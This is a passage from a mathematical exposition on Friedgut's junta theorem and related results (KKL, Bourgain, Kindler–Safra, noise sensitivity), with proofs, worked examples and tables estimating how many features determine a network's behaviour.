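A Boolean function of degree at most m cannot have very small non-zero influences, because a polynomial of degree at most m in ±1 variables is non-zero on at least a fraction 2^(-m) of inputs unless it is zero everywhere. We can write such a polynomial as a + x_n b, where a and b do not involve x_n. If b is zero everywhere, x_n is irrelevant and we can drop it. Otherwise b has degree at most m-1, and wherever b is non-zero, a + b and a - b cannot both be 0. The polynomial is therefore non-zero on at least half as large a fraction of inputs as b is. Repeating the argument on b halves the fraction at most m times, since the degree falls by at least one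 each time.

If a Boolean function f has degree at most k, its derivative D_i f has degree at most k-1 and is non-zero exactly where variable i is pivotal. A non-zero multilinear polynomial of degree d is non-zero on at least a 2^(-d) fraction of Boolean inputs, so each influence is either 0 or at least 2^(-(k-1)). The total influence is at most k, because it is the average size of the sets in the Fourier expansion, weighted by their squared coefficients. Dividing k by the minimum non-zero influence shows that f depends on at most k·2^(k-1) variables. A behaviour whose interactions never involve more than ten features therefore depends on at most 5,120 of them, even if the network has a million.

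Low total influence is a weaker assumption. It permits some weight on sets of every size, so influences can be positive and as small as we like. We have to choose one cut-off for the size of the sets and another for the influences, and show that the weight we discard is small.

### The proof

Write I for I(f). The only result we need from the KKL proof is the inequality for a single variable,

Σ (1/3)^(|S|-1) f̂(S)² ≤ Inf_i(f)^{3/2}, summed over all sets S that contain i,

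which came from hypercontractivity.

We first drop the terms of the Fourier expansion that involve more than d = 2I/ε variables. The total influence I is the average size of the sets S, weighted by f̂(S)², so by Markov's inequality the dropped terms have total weight at most I/d = ε/2.

Let J be the set of variables with influence at least τ, a threshold we will choose later. The influences add up to I, so J has at most I/τ members.

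The main task is to bound the weight on sets that have at most d variables but are not contained in J. Take a variable i outside J. For sets of at most d variables, the factor (1/3)^(|S|-1) is at least (1/3)^(d-1), so we can remove it from the KKL inequality at the cost of multiplying by 3^(d-1):

If Inf_i(f) ≤ τ, then the sum of f̂(S)² over all sets S that contain i and have at most d variables satisfies Σ f̂(S)² ≤ 3^(d-1) · Inf_i(f)^{3/2} ≤ 3^(d-1) · √τ · Inf_i(f).

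The last inequality holds because i is outside J and so has influence below τ. Every set that we want to count contains at least one such i. Adding up over all i outside J therefore bounds the whole of this weight by

3^(d-1) · √τ · I.

We want this to be ε/2 as well. Solving for τ gives

τ = ε² / (4 · I² · 9^(d-1)),

and the number of variables in J is at most

I/τ = 4 · I³ · 9^(d-1) / ε².

Since d is 2I/ε, this has the form that the theorem claims. The factor I³/ε² is at most (I/ε)³, which a slightly larger constant in the exponent absorbs. (If d is less than 1, no non-empty set survives the cut and f is already close to a constant.)

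What remains of f is the polynomial

h(x) = Σ f̂(S) χ_S(x), summed over subsets S of J with at most d variables.

The function h depends only on J, but its values are generally not ±1. By Parseval's identity, the average of (f(x) - h(x))² is the total weight we discarded, which is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. Let g(x) be 1 if h(x) is at least 0, and -1 otherwise. Wherever g disagrees with f, the value h(x) is 0 or has the wrong sign, so it differs from f(x) by at least 1. This can happen on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Hence g is a junta on J that is ε-close to f.

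### The constants

This rounding is wasteful. If we use the majority rule instead, its error is at most the rate at which redrawing the unlisted variables changes the output, and that is only half the leftover weight. We can therefore afford to discard weight 2ε and still be ε-close to f. O'Donnell takes advantage of this by cutting at I/ε instead of 2I/ε. With that cut, the calculation above gives a list of at most

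I³ · 9^(I/ε - 1) / ε²

variables. Halving the exponent makes an enormous difference, although for I = 2 and ε = 0.1 the bound is still about 10^21.

The 9 comes from the amount of noise in the KKL inequality, and other amounts give slightly better bases. *On The Influences of Variables on Boolean Functions in Product Spaces* (2009) states Friedgut's theorem with the bound exp((2 + √(2 log(4M)/M)) · M), where M is I/ε. For large M, the base is close to e², or about 7.4.

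Some presentations differ only in their definitions. Hatami's *COMP760, Lectures 9-11* uses outputs 0 and 1 and the resampling influence, and cuts the expansion at four times the total influence divided by ε. For fair bits, the resampling influence is half the flip influence, so this cut-off is the same as 2I/ε. The discarded weight must also be four times smaller, because rounding at ½ can fail once h differs from f by ½. But a 0/1 function has a quarter of the non-constant weight of the corresponding ±1 function, so the two factors of four cancel.

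### Why it is not enough that each variable is weak

Every variable outside the list changes the output with probability less than τ, but choosing a small τ is not enough to justify ignoring them all.

But there may be very many unlisted variables. If we redraw them one after another, the probability that the output changes at some point is at most half the sum of their influences. That sum can be nearly as large as I, and lowering τ need not reduce it, because a function can have twice as many variables with half the influence each. This is why Friedgut calls the bound on their collective effect the heart of the argument. The proof works because the KKL inequality replaces each influence by its 3/2 power. The sum of Inf_i(f)^{3/2} over the unlisted variables is at most √τ · I, which goes to 0 as τ does, however many variables there are.

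The shortcut fails on the large tribes function from the previous section, which has 999,991 features, each with influence 0.0000097, and a total influence of 9.7. Suppose we set a threshold of 0.0001, so that we ignore any feature that matters on fewer than one input in 10,000. The list is then empty. With no features to read, our best guess is that the behaviour never occurs, which is wrong on the 36% of inputs where it does.

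For this function, √τ · I is about 0.03 if we set τ just above 0.0000097. The proof then bounds the weight on single features by 0.03, on sets of up to two features by 0.09, and on sets of up to three by 0.27. By order five the bound exceeds 1 and gives no information. To get an error of 10% from the first version of the proof, we would need a useful bound up to order 194. An influence of one in 100,000 is therefore not small by the theorem's standard, and the theorem's threshold would put every feature on the list.

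Majority does not satisfy the theorem's assumption of low total influence. Each voter has little influence alone, but together they decide the outcome, and with a million voters the total influence is 798.

The argument also depends on the output being two-valued. For the real-valued function (x₁ + … + x_n)/√n, the cut at order d and the choice of J still work, and only the KKL inequality fails. Any k variables account for only k/n of the variance, so no short list is enough. Han (2023), in *On the Analysis of Boolean Functions and Fourier-Entropy-Influence Conjecture*, uses the same example to show that a real-valued function's weight can be spread over arbitrarily many terms even when its total influence is 1.

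Kelman and colleagues prove the theorem without hypercontractivity, and the intuition they give for KKL helps to explain why a function that depends on many variables of small influence must have large total influence. Suppose the terms of f typically involve about d variables. Fix most of the variables at random, leaving each one free with probability 1/d. A term of d variables will then often have just one free variable left, so imagine that the remaining function always equals a single variable or its negation, with the values we fixed determining which one. A particular variable j can be this deciding variable for at most a fraction Inf_j(f) of the settings. If all influences are small, the cube of settings must therefore be divided into many small regions, each with its own deciding variable. A region containing a fraction μ of the cube's corners has on average at least log₂(1/μ) edges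 leaving it per corner, so small regions have a lot of boundary. Crossing a boundary edge replaces one deciding variable with another, which changes the output about half the time, so the total influence has to be large.

### Finding the list

The proof constructs J as the set of variables whose influence is above a threshold. Finding J doesn't require a search through combinations of features, because a variable's influence already includes its interactions with other variables. For example, if a behaviour occurs when exactly one of two features is present, both features are in J.

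Measuring influences is simple but takes many evaluations. Suppose a behaviour of a million features has total influence 10, and we want to find every feature with influence at least 0.001. There are at most 10,000 of these. If we draw 14,000 random inputs and flip each feature in turn at each input, then with 99% probability each of these features will change the output at least once. That takes 14 billion evaluations. The threshold τ from the proof is far too small for this procedure, because the number of inputs needed grows like 1/τ. An auditor would do better to start with a practical threshold, randomly redraw all the features below it, and measure how often the output changes.

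When a function is monotone, ordinary data are enough to estimate a feature's influence, without flipping the feature. The influence is the difference between the probability of the behaviour when the feature is active and the probability when it is inactive. *Influence as soft sparsity* (Biau, 2026) uses this to estimate monotone functions with values between 0 and 1 from N noisy observations at random inputs. The method keeps the features whose estimated influence exceeds a threshold, estimates the coefficients of low-order terms in those features, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. If the total influence is at most K, the mean squared error is at most a constant times K/√(log N), almost regardless of the number of features.

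Biau compares this with linear regression, where a limit on the sum of the absolute coefficients lets a few of them have most of the effect without forcing most of them to be 0. But the guarantee improves very slowly with N. Halving the error bound requires raising N to the fourth power, for example from a thousand observations to a trillion. Biau also proves that, provided K is not too large, no method can achieve a worst-case error below order K²/(log N)^{3/2}, so a slow rate is unavoidable.

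### From listed features to a description

Before rounding, the approximating function h uses only interactions of at most d features, but it can still have many terms. With 1,000 listed features and interactions of up to five, there are about 8.3 trillion possible terms. For a fixed error, the proof limits the number of terms to exp(O(I²)). For a balanced function, at least one of these terms therefore has a coefficient of magnitude at least exp(-O(I²)), so the output has some correlation, perhaps a tiny one, with the parity of a small set of features.

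A 1996 conjecture by Friedgut and Kalai implies that exp(O(I)) terms are always enough for a fixed error. Han (2023) describes progress on it as slow. A proof would make the description much shorter without changing the list of features.

A function with high total influence can still have a short list. For example, suppose a function of a million features equals x₁ unless ten particular other features are all active, in which case it equals the parity of all million. It disagrees with x₁ on only one input in 2,048. But on the one input in 1,024 where the ten features are active, flipping almost any feature changes the output, which raises the total influence to about 978. An auditor who looked only at total influence would wrongly conclude that this function has no short list.

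Eldan and colleagues prove a stronger version of the theorem that is less affected by such rare inputs. Let s(x) be the number of variables pivotal at x, so total influence is the average of s(x). They show that f is close to a junta if the average of s(x)^p is bounded for some fixed p with ½ < p ≤ 1. Friedgut's theorem is the case p = 1. In the example, the average of s(x)^0.6 is only about 4.9.

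Changing the input distribution can sometimes make total influence low. In a 2026 note on coalitions for monotone functions of continuous inputs, Friedgut gives a proof that ChatGPT-6 Astra found when asked to use the junta theorem in place of a much deeper theorem of Hatami's. The proof sets each variable to one of its two extremes with a small probability ρ, and gradually shifts that probability from the low extreme to the high one. The average output can rise by at most 1 during this shift, and its rate of increase is a form of total influence. At some point this total is therefore at most 1/ρ, and the junta theorem applies. Although the theorem's bound is exponential, if ρ is a suitable multiple of 1/(ε log n), the resulting list has at most √n variables, far fewer than the order of n/(ε log n) that the coalition is allowed.

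The length of the list depends mainly on the cut-off d, and the choice d = 2I/ε assumes the worst about high-order terms. If a function is known to have less weight on those terms, a lower cut-off gives a shorter list. O'Donnell gives the example of an OR of ANDs, each on at most w variables (tribes is a special case). Its weight above order C · w · log(1/ε), for some constant C, is at most ε. The list then needs only (1/ε)^O(w) variables, so for fixed w its length grows as a power of 1/ε instead of exponentially in 1/ε. The proof still uses total influence to bound the sum over unlisted variables, so a bound on high-order weight alone is not enough for this argument.

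## Is it enough that high-order interactions carry little weight?

Friedgut's proof uses total influence twice, first to limit the weight of f on large sets of variables and then to limit the combined effect of the variables left off the list. But total influence can be high even when large sets carry almost no weight. For example, the earlier function of a million features equals x₁ unless ten other features are all active, in which case it equals the parity of all million. Its total influence is about 978. The Fourier tail at level k, written W^{≥k}(f), is the total weight of f on sets of at least k variables. For this function, W^{≥12}(f) is only 1/1,024, because the parity matters only on the one input in 1,024 where the ten features are all active.

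Low total influence implies a small tail, since Markov's inequality gives W^{≥k}(f) ≤ I(f)/k. The example shows that the converse is false, so a junta theorem that assumed only a small tail would cover functions that Friedgut's theorem does not. Several such theorems exist, and they differ mainly in how small the tail must be. The best requires only that it be at most a small multiple of 1/√k.

### Almost no interactions

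For the lowest level, Friedgut, Kalai and Assaf Naor proved in 2002 that if W^{≥2}(f) is at most ε, then f is O(ε)-close (within a fixed multiple of ε) to a function of at most one variable, meaning x_i, its negation or a constant.

If f has no interactions at all, it equals a₀ + a₁x₁ + … + a_n x_n. Flipping x_i changes this sum by 2a_i, and a function with values ±1 can only change by 0 or ±2, so every a_i is 0, 1 or -1. Their squares add up to at most 1 by Parseval's identity, so at most one a_i is non-zero.

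For the approximate case, suppose that f is balanced and let ℓ = a₁x₁ + … + a_n x_n be the part of f without interactions. Its squared coefficients add up to 1 - ε. Since ℓ is close to f at most inputs, ℓ² is close to 1 at most inputs. If we multiply out the square, the terms that vary are 2a_i a_j x_i x_j, and their variance is

4 Σ_{i<j} a_i² a_j² = 2((1 - ε)² - Σ a_i⁴).

By hypercontractivity, the variance of a degree-2 polynomial can't come only from a few rare inputs, so this variance is O(ε). Therefore Σ a_i⁴ is at least 1 - O(ε). That sum is at most the largest a_i², so one coefficient is within O(ε) of ±1, and f nearly always equals the corresponding variable or its negation.

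A majority vote has 64% of its weight on single voters and the other 36% on interactions. Each ballot only adds to a total, but comparing that total with a threshold creates interactions. By the theorem, any yes-or-no rule that adds up many small contributions has a substantial share of its weight on interactions, unless it is nearly constant.

### Interactions up to a fixed order

Kindler and Safra extended the result to higher levels. Dinur, Filmus and Harsha (2017) state the extension in *Low degree almost Boolean functions are sparse juntas*. For every k, if W^{≥k+1}(f) = ε is below a threshold that depends only on k, some Boolean function g with no terms of more than k variables disagrees with f on at most about ε/4 of inputs. Such a g depends on at most k · 2^(k-1) variables, by Nisan and Szegedy's bound, which we proved in the previous section. The limit on the list's length therefore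 depends only on k.

No function g of this kind could do better. If two functions with values ±1 disagree on a fraction η of inputs, their average squared difference is 4η. Since g has no terms above level k, that average is at least ε, so η is at least ε/4.

The threshold is the problem. For fair bits, Kindler and Safra (2004), in *Noise-Resistant Boolean-Functions are Juntas*, need a tail below 1/(M · 6,561^k), where M is an unspecified constant. For interactions of up to five features this is less than 10^-19/M, far too small to check by sampling. Their manuscript also contains a theorem with a much milder condition. For any whole number m, a tail well below k^{-(1+1/m)} is enough, and a tail of weight ε then gives a list of O(k · 2^k/ε) variables. (Both theorems extend to inputs with a fixed bias, but the guarantees weaken as the features become rarer.)

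### Bourgain's theorem

Bourgain's theorem of 2002 allows a larger tail still. In the original version, as Kindler and Safra quote it, we fix an error ε and any positive η. If the tail is below a certain constant times k^{-1/2-η}, then f is ε-close to a junta on k · 10^k variables. Kindler, Kirshner and O'Donnell (2018), in *Gaussian noise sensitivity and Fourier tails*, later got rid of the η, which leads to the sharp form:

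If W^{≥k}(f) ≤ ε/√k, then f is O(ε)-close to a junta on at most 2^{O(k)}/ε^{O(1)} variables.

Mathematicians often use such theorems to turn a question about n variables into one about a bounded number. In *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation*, Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues (2019) studied a panel of judges who vote on two claims and on whether both are true. They wanted to know which voting rules nearly always give consistent verdicts. They first showed that the rules they had to analyse have rapidly shrinking tails, so each is close to a junta by the theorem of Bourgain or of Kindler and Safra. This left essentially a problem about a fixed number of judges, which they could solve exactly. The rule must be close to a constant or to an AND, under which the panel accepts a claim only if every judge in some fixed group accepts it.

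### The same condition in terms of noise

The noise sensitivity of f at rate δ, written NS_δ(f), is the probability that the output changes when we flip each input independently with probability δ. We can estimate it with two evaluations of f per sample. Kindler and Safra ask how often the result of an election changes when some voters regret their choice and vote again at random.

Flipping each input with probability δ gives the same noisy copy as in the KKL proof with ρ = 1 - 2δ, so

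NS_δ(f) = ½ Σ_S (1 - (1 - 2δ)^|S|) f̂(S)².

Sets of at least 1/(2δ) variables lose at least 63% of their weight in this sum, so the tail at level 1/(2δ) is at most 3.2 times the noise sensitivity. Khot and Naor make the same kind of conversion in *Nonembeddability theorems via Fourier analysis*. In terms of noise sensitivity, Bourgain's theorem is that if NS_δ(f) ≤ ε√δ, then f is O(ε)-close to a junta on 2^{O(1/δ)}/ε^{O(1)} variables.

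| Function | Noise sensitivity at δ = 1% | At δ = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Single variable x₁ | 1% | 0.01% |
| Tribes, 1,024 blocks of 10 | 6.7% | 0.074% |
| Majority of a million | 6.4% | 0.64% |
| Parity of a million | 50% | 50% |

At 1% noise, tribes and majority have almost the same noise sensitivity. When the noise falls by a factor of 100, the noise sensitivity of tribes falls by a factor of 91 and that of majority by a factor of only 10, so an auditor who measured at a single rate could miss the difference. At the lower rate, tribes meets the condition of Bourgain's theorem with ε of about 0.07. But the theorem's bound on the length of the list is exponential in 1/δ = 10,000, which far exceeds the function's 10,240 variables, so the bound doesn't exclude any of them.

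Changing a function on a small fraction of inputs has little effect on its noise sensitivity. The function with total influence 978 differs from x₁ on one input in 2,048, so at 1% noise its sensitivity is at most 1.1%, compared with 1% for x₁.

### Majority marks the boundary

We can calculate majority's tail from its noise sensitivity. By Sheppard's formula, if x and y have correlation ρ in each variable, then the average of Maj(x)Maj(y) is close to (2/π) arcsin ρ for a large number of voters. This average is also Σ ρ^|S| f̂(S)², so the weight on sets of size j is the coefficient of ρ^j in

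(2/π)(ρ + ρ³/6 + 3ρ⁵/40 + …).

With many voters, the majority function has 64% of its weight on single voters, 11% on triples and 5% on sets of five. The weight on sets of odd size j shrinks like j^{-3/2}, so the total weight on sets of more than k voters is about 0.51/√k, as long as k is much smaller than the number of voters. That total is 5% for k = 100 and still 0.5% for k = 10,000.

Majority therefore meets Bourgain's condition at every such level with ε = 0.51. This is consistent with his theorem, because every Boolean function is ½-close to a constant. But majority also shows that √k cannot be replaced by a smaller power of k. If a tail of ε/k^{0.49} were enough, majority would satisfy the condition with an ε that shrinks as k grows. It would then have to be close to a junta whose size doesn't depend on the number of voters, which is impossible because no short list of voters reliably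 predicts a majority.

### Why weak variables produce a heavy tail

Khot and Naor reproduced Bourgain's argument and tracked its constants because they needed explicit bounds to show that edit distance between strings does not fit well into a simpler geometry. The low-order influence of a variable is the total weight of the sets that contain it and have at most k members. These influences sum to at most k, whatever the total influence is. A list J of all variables with low-order influence at least β therefore has at most k/β members, even without a bound on total influence.

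It remains to show that the leftover weight, on sets not contained in J, is small. We group these sets by how many unlisted variables they contain: one, two to three, four to seven, and so on up to k. There are about log₂ k groups, so at least one has roughly a 1/log₂ k fraction of the leftover weight or more. Say the sets in that group have about m unlisted variables each. We leave each unlisted variable free with probability of order 1/m and fix all other variables at random. Many of the sets now have exactly one free variable, so the remaining function has noticeable weight w on single variables. Since β is small, w is spread over many variables.

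Suppose we now redraw a small random fraction t of the free variables. Since no variable holds much of the weight w, the redrawn ones carry about tw of it. A real-valued function could change by a small amount, √(tw), at every input, but a yes-or-no output can only change completely, so it has to do so on a fraction of inputs of order √(tw), up to a logarithmic factor. A set with s free variables contains a redrawn one with probability at most ts. For small t this is far less than √t, so small sets can't account for this many changes, and large sets must account for the rest.

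Redrawing 1% of the votes changes a majority outcome 4.5% of the time. If a single vote determined the outcome, redrawing 1% would change it only 0.5% of the time, because that vote would usually not be among those redrawn.

If τ is the tail at level k, the resulting bound on the leftover weight of sets with fewer than k variables is

C^{√(log(2/τ) · log log k)} · (τ√k + 4^k √β).

The term τ√k is the reason that the tail has to be small compared with 1/√k. We can make the other term small by choosing β of order ε²/16^k, which allows a list of k · 16^k/ε² variables. The factor in front is a nuisance. For tails near the boundary it grows more slowly than any power of k but faster than any power of log k. Kindler and colleagues simplified the argument and brought this loss down to (log k)^{1.5}. (For outputs anywhere between -1 and 1 the argument fails, and Dinur, Friedgut and colleagues (2006),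 in *On the Fourier tails of bounded functions over the discrete cube*, could guarantee a junta only for tails below exp(-O(k² log k)).)

### The route through Gaussian space

To remove the loss completely, Kindler and colleagues first solved the problem for inputs that are independent Gaussian numbers instead of coin flips. Let X and Z be two independent inputs, and let X_θ = X cos θ + Z sin θ. As θ goes from 0° to 90°, X_θ moves from X to Z, and at every angle it has the same distribution as X. Let R(θ) be the probability that f(X) ≠ f(X_θ).

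The quarter turn can be split into 90 steps of one degree. If the outputs at the two ends differ, the output changed on at least one step, and each step has the same probability of a change. So R(90°) is at most 90 · R(1°). At 90° the two inputs are independent, and the outputs differ with probability Var(f)/2. Hence R(1°) is at least Var(f)/180. Majority attains this bound in the limit of many voters, since by Sheppard's formula a rotation by θ changes its outcome with probability θ/180°. The same argument works with other numbers of steps.

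The same reasoning gives R(2θ) ≤ 2R(θ), which implies a lower bound on the tail. (In Gaussian space, Hermite polynomials play the role of parities.) Let θ, in radians, be a small multiple of 1/√k. The contribution to R(θ) from terms of degree below k is nearly proportional to θ², so doubling θ roughly quadruples it. Since R as a whole can at most double, terms of degree k or more must contribute about as much to R(θ) as all the lower ones together. R(θ) is at least of order Var(f) · θ, so the tail must be at least of order Var(f)/√k.

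The proof returns to coin flips using the invariance principle, by which, if no variable has much influence, the values of a low-degree polynomial have nearly the same distribution for coin flips as for Gaussians. So the tail bound also holds for Boolean functions whose variables are all weak. To get a junta, we list the influential variables and fix them at random. If the remaining function typically has variance v, its tail is at least of order v/√k. On average this tail can't exceed the original one, because fixing variables only makes sets smaller. So if the original tail is ε/√k, the average remaining variance is O(ε). This average equals the leftover weight, so the majority rule on the listed variables is wrong on only O(ε) of inputs. A complete proof also has to handle variables that are weak on average but become influential when the listed variables are fixed in a particular way.

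### What this adds to Friedgut's theorem

Bourgain's theorem implies Friedgut's, but with a worse bound. If f has total influence I, its tail at level k is at most I/k, which equals ε/√k when k = (I/ε)². When I ≥ 1, Bourgain's theorem then gives a junta with at most 2^{O((I/ε)²)} variables, while Friedgut's own bound is 2^{O(I/ε)}. For I = 2 and ε = 0.1, the exponents are 400 and 20, ignoring constants.

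| Theorem | Assumption | Error | Variables in the junta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedgut, Kalai and Naor | W^{≥2}(f) ≤ ε | O(ε) | 1 |
| Kindler and Safra | W^{≥k+1}(f) = ε, exponentially small in k | about ε/4 | k · 2^(k-1) |
| Bourgain, sharp form | W^{≥k}(f) ≤ ε/√k | O(ε) | 2^{O(k)}/ε^{O(1)} |
| Friedgut | I(f) = I | ε | 2^{O(I/ε)} |

Bourgain's theorem is the better choice when the tail is much smaller than total influence would suggest. In the example with total influence 978, the tail at level 12 satisfies the condition with ε = 0.0034. The junta size is then exponential in 12, apart from a power of 1/ε. For the same ε, the exponent in Friedgut's theorem is about 290,000 before constants, so its bound is far larger than the total number of variables, which is one million.

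### Halfspaces

A halfspace returns "yes" when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. Majority is one, and so is any linear classifier that reads a list of active and inactive features. For these functions, Diakonikolas, Jaiswal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Distribution of the Fourier Spectrum of Halfspaces*, found a junta of size

O((1/δ²) · log(1/δ) · log(1/ε)),

which is exponentially smaller than Bourgain's 2^{O(1/δ)}. At 1% noise, the factor 1/δ² is 10,000, whereas 2^{1/δ} is about 10^30. In return, the noise sensitivity must be below roughly ε²√δ instead of ε√δ.

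Their intuition is that a halfspace less sensitive to noise than majority must be quite unlike majority, and so should depend on few variables. To prove it, they order the weights from largest to smallest and look for the first weight that is small compared with the remaining ones, meaning at most δ times the square root of the sum of squares of all weights from that one on.

If the first weight is this small, the weighted sum is close to Gaussian. The function then behaves like a majority vote with a shifted threshold, so it is either nearly constant or too sensitive to noise. If instead many weights come before the first one this small, each of them accounts for more than a fraction δ² of the remaining sum of squares, so that sum shrinks geometrically. After about (1/δ²) · log(1/δ) · log(1/ε) weights, the rest hardly ever affect the output.

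In the intermediate case, Diakonikolas and colleagues randomly fix the variables before that point. If nearly all settings leave an almost constant function, the fixed variables form the junta. Otherwise, at least a fraction ε of the settings leave a function resembling a majority vote, with noise sensitivity of about ε√δ or more. The overall noise sensitivity is then at least about ε²√δ, which contradicts the assumption. The extra factor of ε comes from this step, and they suspect it isn't necessary.

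### Moments of the number of pivotal variables

We can also reach a small tail from a condition between low total influence and low noise sensitivity. As the previous section mentioned, Eldan and colleagues need only a bound on the average of s(x)^p for some fixed p above ½, where s(x) is the number of variables pivotal at x. The reason for the ½ is that

average of s(x)^p ≥ c · k^p · W^{≥k}(f) for ½ ≤ p ≤ 1.

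For p = ½, the proof begins with the vector of all the derivatives D_i f(x), whose length is √s(x). The average length of a random vector is at least the length of its average, and the average of D_i f is f̂({i}), so the average of √s(x) is at least the square root of the single-variable weight. To extend this bound to weight at higher levels, the proof fixes variables at random, as in Bourgain's argument. Leaving each variable free with probability 1/k shrinks √s(x) by a factor of about √k.

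If the average of s(x)^p is at most A, the tail is at most of order A/k^p. For p above ½ this eventually falls below any fixed multiple of 1/√k, so Bourgain's theorem applies, but only at a level k of order (A/ε)^{1/(p-½)}, where the exponent is 10 for p = 0.6. Eldan and colleagues worked directly with the moments and reduced the size of the junta to 2^{C(A/ε)^{1/p}}, where C depends on how far p is above ½ and the exponent 1/p is about 1.67 for p = 0.6. The exponent 1/p is the best possible, because the average of s(x)^p for the tribes function is of order (log n)^p.

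The theorem fails at p = ½, and majority is again the counterexample. With a large odd number n of voters, someone is pivotal only when the margin is a single vote, which happens with probability about 1.6/√n. About half the voters are then pivotal, so the average of √s(x) is about 1.13 however many voters there are. For p = 0.6, the average of s(x)^{0.6} grows, but only like n^{0.1}. For about a million voters it is 4.2, while the function that almost always equals x₁ has a larger value, 4.9. An auditor who measured only this moment for a million features would therefore rank the two functions in the wrong order.

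## How long is the list, and can it be shortened?

For a particular network, Friedgut's theorem is useful only if its list is shorter than the number of features n. With the cut-off at 2I/ε, the list has at most

4 · I³ · 9^(2I/ε - 1) / ε²

variables. For a total influence of I = 1 and an error of ε = ½, that is 11,664 variables, or about 1% of a million features. For ε = ¼ it is about 306 million, which is more features than the network has, so the bound excludes none of them. The smaller figure isn't worth much either, because every Boolean function is ½-close to a constant, and a constant needs no list.

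Part of the problem is the wasteful rounding. The majority rule raises the weight we can leave out from ε to 2ε, and we can also choose the cut-off D freely. The terms of more than D variables have weight at most I/(D+1), which leaves 2ε - I/(D+1) for the weak variables, and the list then has at most

I³ · 9^(D-1) / (2ε - I/(D+1))²

members. The last column of the table uses the whole number D that makes this smallest.

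| Total influence I | Error ε | Cut at 2I/ε | Cut at I/ε, majority rule | Best cut-off, majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 11,664 | 36 | 4 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 306 million | 11,664 | 324 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 612 million | 583,200 |
| 1 | 1/10 | 5.4 × 10^20 | 39 billion | 5.9 million |
| 2 | 1/10 | 5.3 × 10^40 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 9.4 × 10^12 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 3.1 × 10^195 | 3.0 × 10^99 | 3.7 × 10^54 |

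Apart from smaller factors, the three columns grow like 81^(I/ε), 9^(I/ε) and 3^(I/ε). The reductions are huge, but even the last column exceeds a million once I/ε is above about 8.

For I = 1, we can compare the bounds with the number of features actually needed. The inequality I(f) ≥ 2α log₂(1/α), where α is the probability of the rarer output, implies that a function with total influence at most 1 has either α ≤ ¼ or α = ½. The function is ¼-close to a constant in the first case and is a single variable or its negation in the second. So one feature is always enough for an error of ¼, whereas the bounds in the table are 306 million, 11,664 and 324.

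### What no proof can avoid

It would be natural to hope that a cleverer proof could bring the other rows down in the same way. But an example in *On the Proof of Friedgut's DNF Conjecture* rules this out for large total influence. Take 2^K blocks of K features each, and let f be "yes" when every block has at least one active feature. (This is the tribes function with active and inactive exchanged and the output negated.) The calculation we used for tribes gives

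I(f) = 2K · (1 - 2^(-K))^(2^K - 1),

which is never more than K and is about 0.74K when K is large.

Let g be any function that reads only k features. Switching off everything in a randomly chosen block of a random "yes" input y gives a "no" input x. If g reads nothing in that block, then g(x) = g(y), so g is wrong on one of the two. The k features lie in at most k blocks, so g is wrong on x or y with probability at least 1 - k/2^K. For large K, the "yes" inputs make up about 37% of all inputs, and so do the inputs with exactly one inactive block, from which x is a uniform draw. So g is wrong on at least about 0.37 · (1 - k/2^K) of all inputs. An error of 10% therefore requires k to be at least about 0.73 · 2^K, which means the list must be exponentially long in the total influence.

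With K = 16 there are 1,048,576 features and the total influence is 11.8. The argument above gives a lower bound of 47,700 features for the list, but the true minimum is far larger. Some pairs of inputs differ in one feature and have different outputs. By symmetry, a fraction 1 - k/n of these pairs differ in a feature that g doesn't read, and g must be wrong on at least one input of each such pair. Each wrong input belongs to only as many of these pairs as it has pivotal features, which is at most 16 for a "no" input and about 16 on average for a "yes" input. Allowing for the "yes" inputs that have more, g is wrong on at least 0.37 · (1 - k/n) - 0.04 of inputs. Keeping the error to 10% therefore requires reading at least 62% of the features, and reading 76% of the blocks in full is enough.

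A different example shows how the list's length depends on the allowed error. Suppose 20 context features spell out a binary number that selects one of 2^20 = 1,048,576 content features, and the output is the value of the selected feature. Each content feature is pivotal only when selected, so together they have total influence 1. Flipping a context feature selects a different content feature, whose value differs half the time, so each context feature has influence 1/2 and the 20 together contribute 10, for a total of 11. If a content feature is missing from the list, any rule that uses only the listed features is wrong half the time when that feature is selected. Keeping the error to 10% therefore requires listing at least 80% of the content features, although only 21 features matter on any one input.

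We can lower this function's total influence to 1.75 by adding three switches and making the output "no" unless all three are active, which happens on one input in eight. But a rule with an overall error of 1.25% can be wrong on at most 10% of the inputs where the switches are active, so it still has to read 80% of the content features. With more switches and more context features, the required list length grows roughly like 2^(I/ε). The best version of Friedgut's argument, with the amount of noise chosen well, gives an upper bound of roughly e^(I/ε). So the base of the exponential can't be far below the 3 in the table's last column, and the theorem's dependence on I/ε is essentially right.

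These are worst cases, and a given behaviour with the same total influence may have a list of five features. An auditor who knows only I and ε cannot tell whether the list is that short or close to the worst case.

### The logarithmic barrier

The bound e^(I/ε) is below n only if I is less than ε · ln n. For a million features, ln n is 13.8, so at 10% error the total influence would have to be below 1.4. With the smaller factors included, the table's bound is already 5.9 million at I = 1, which is more than the number of features. A balanced behaviour has total influence at least 1, so the table's bounds give no information about any balanced behaviour of a million features at 10% error.

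The theorems of KKL and Friedgut can handle more total influence as the number of features n grows, but this limit grows only as log n. The theorems are meaningful while the total influence is a small multiple of log n, and trivial at 100 log n. Kelman, Kindler and colleagues (2019) describe this as a well-known barrier in *Towards a Proof of the Fourier–Entropy Conjecture?*. Many functions of interest are near this limit. For instance, an OR of polynomially many ANDs can have total influence of order log n.

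Above the barrier, the best results used to be about highly symmetric functions. Bourgain and Kalai showed that functions with certain symmetries must have total influence much larger than log n, and Kelman and colleagues sharpened their result. For example, if a graph property doesn't depend on how the vertices are labeled and its variance stays bounded away from zero, its total influence must be at least of order (log n)²/(log log n)².

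Kelman and colleagues also prove that, even without symmetry, if f is balanced, some set of O(I) variables has a Fourier coefficient of magnitude at least 2^(-O(I log I)). Counting alone gives only n^(-O(I)), because there are about n^O(I) sets of that size and the weight might be spread evenly over them. When I is 100 log n, log I is roughly log log n, so the new bound is much better. Even where the junta theorem gives no information, then, the output must be correlated with the parity of some fairly small set of features, though that correlation may be far too weak to measure.

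### Counting interactions instead of features

Even if the list J is short, a complete description of the behaviour on those features can be long, because a truth table has 2^|J| rows. But the polynomial h from Friedgut's proof involves only small sets of listed features, so we could write down its coefficients instead.

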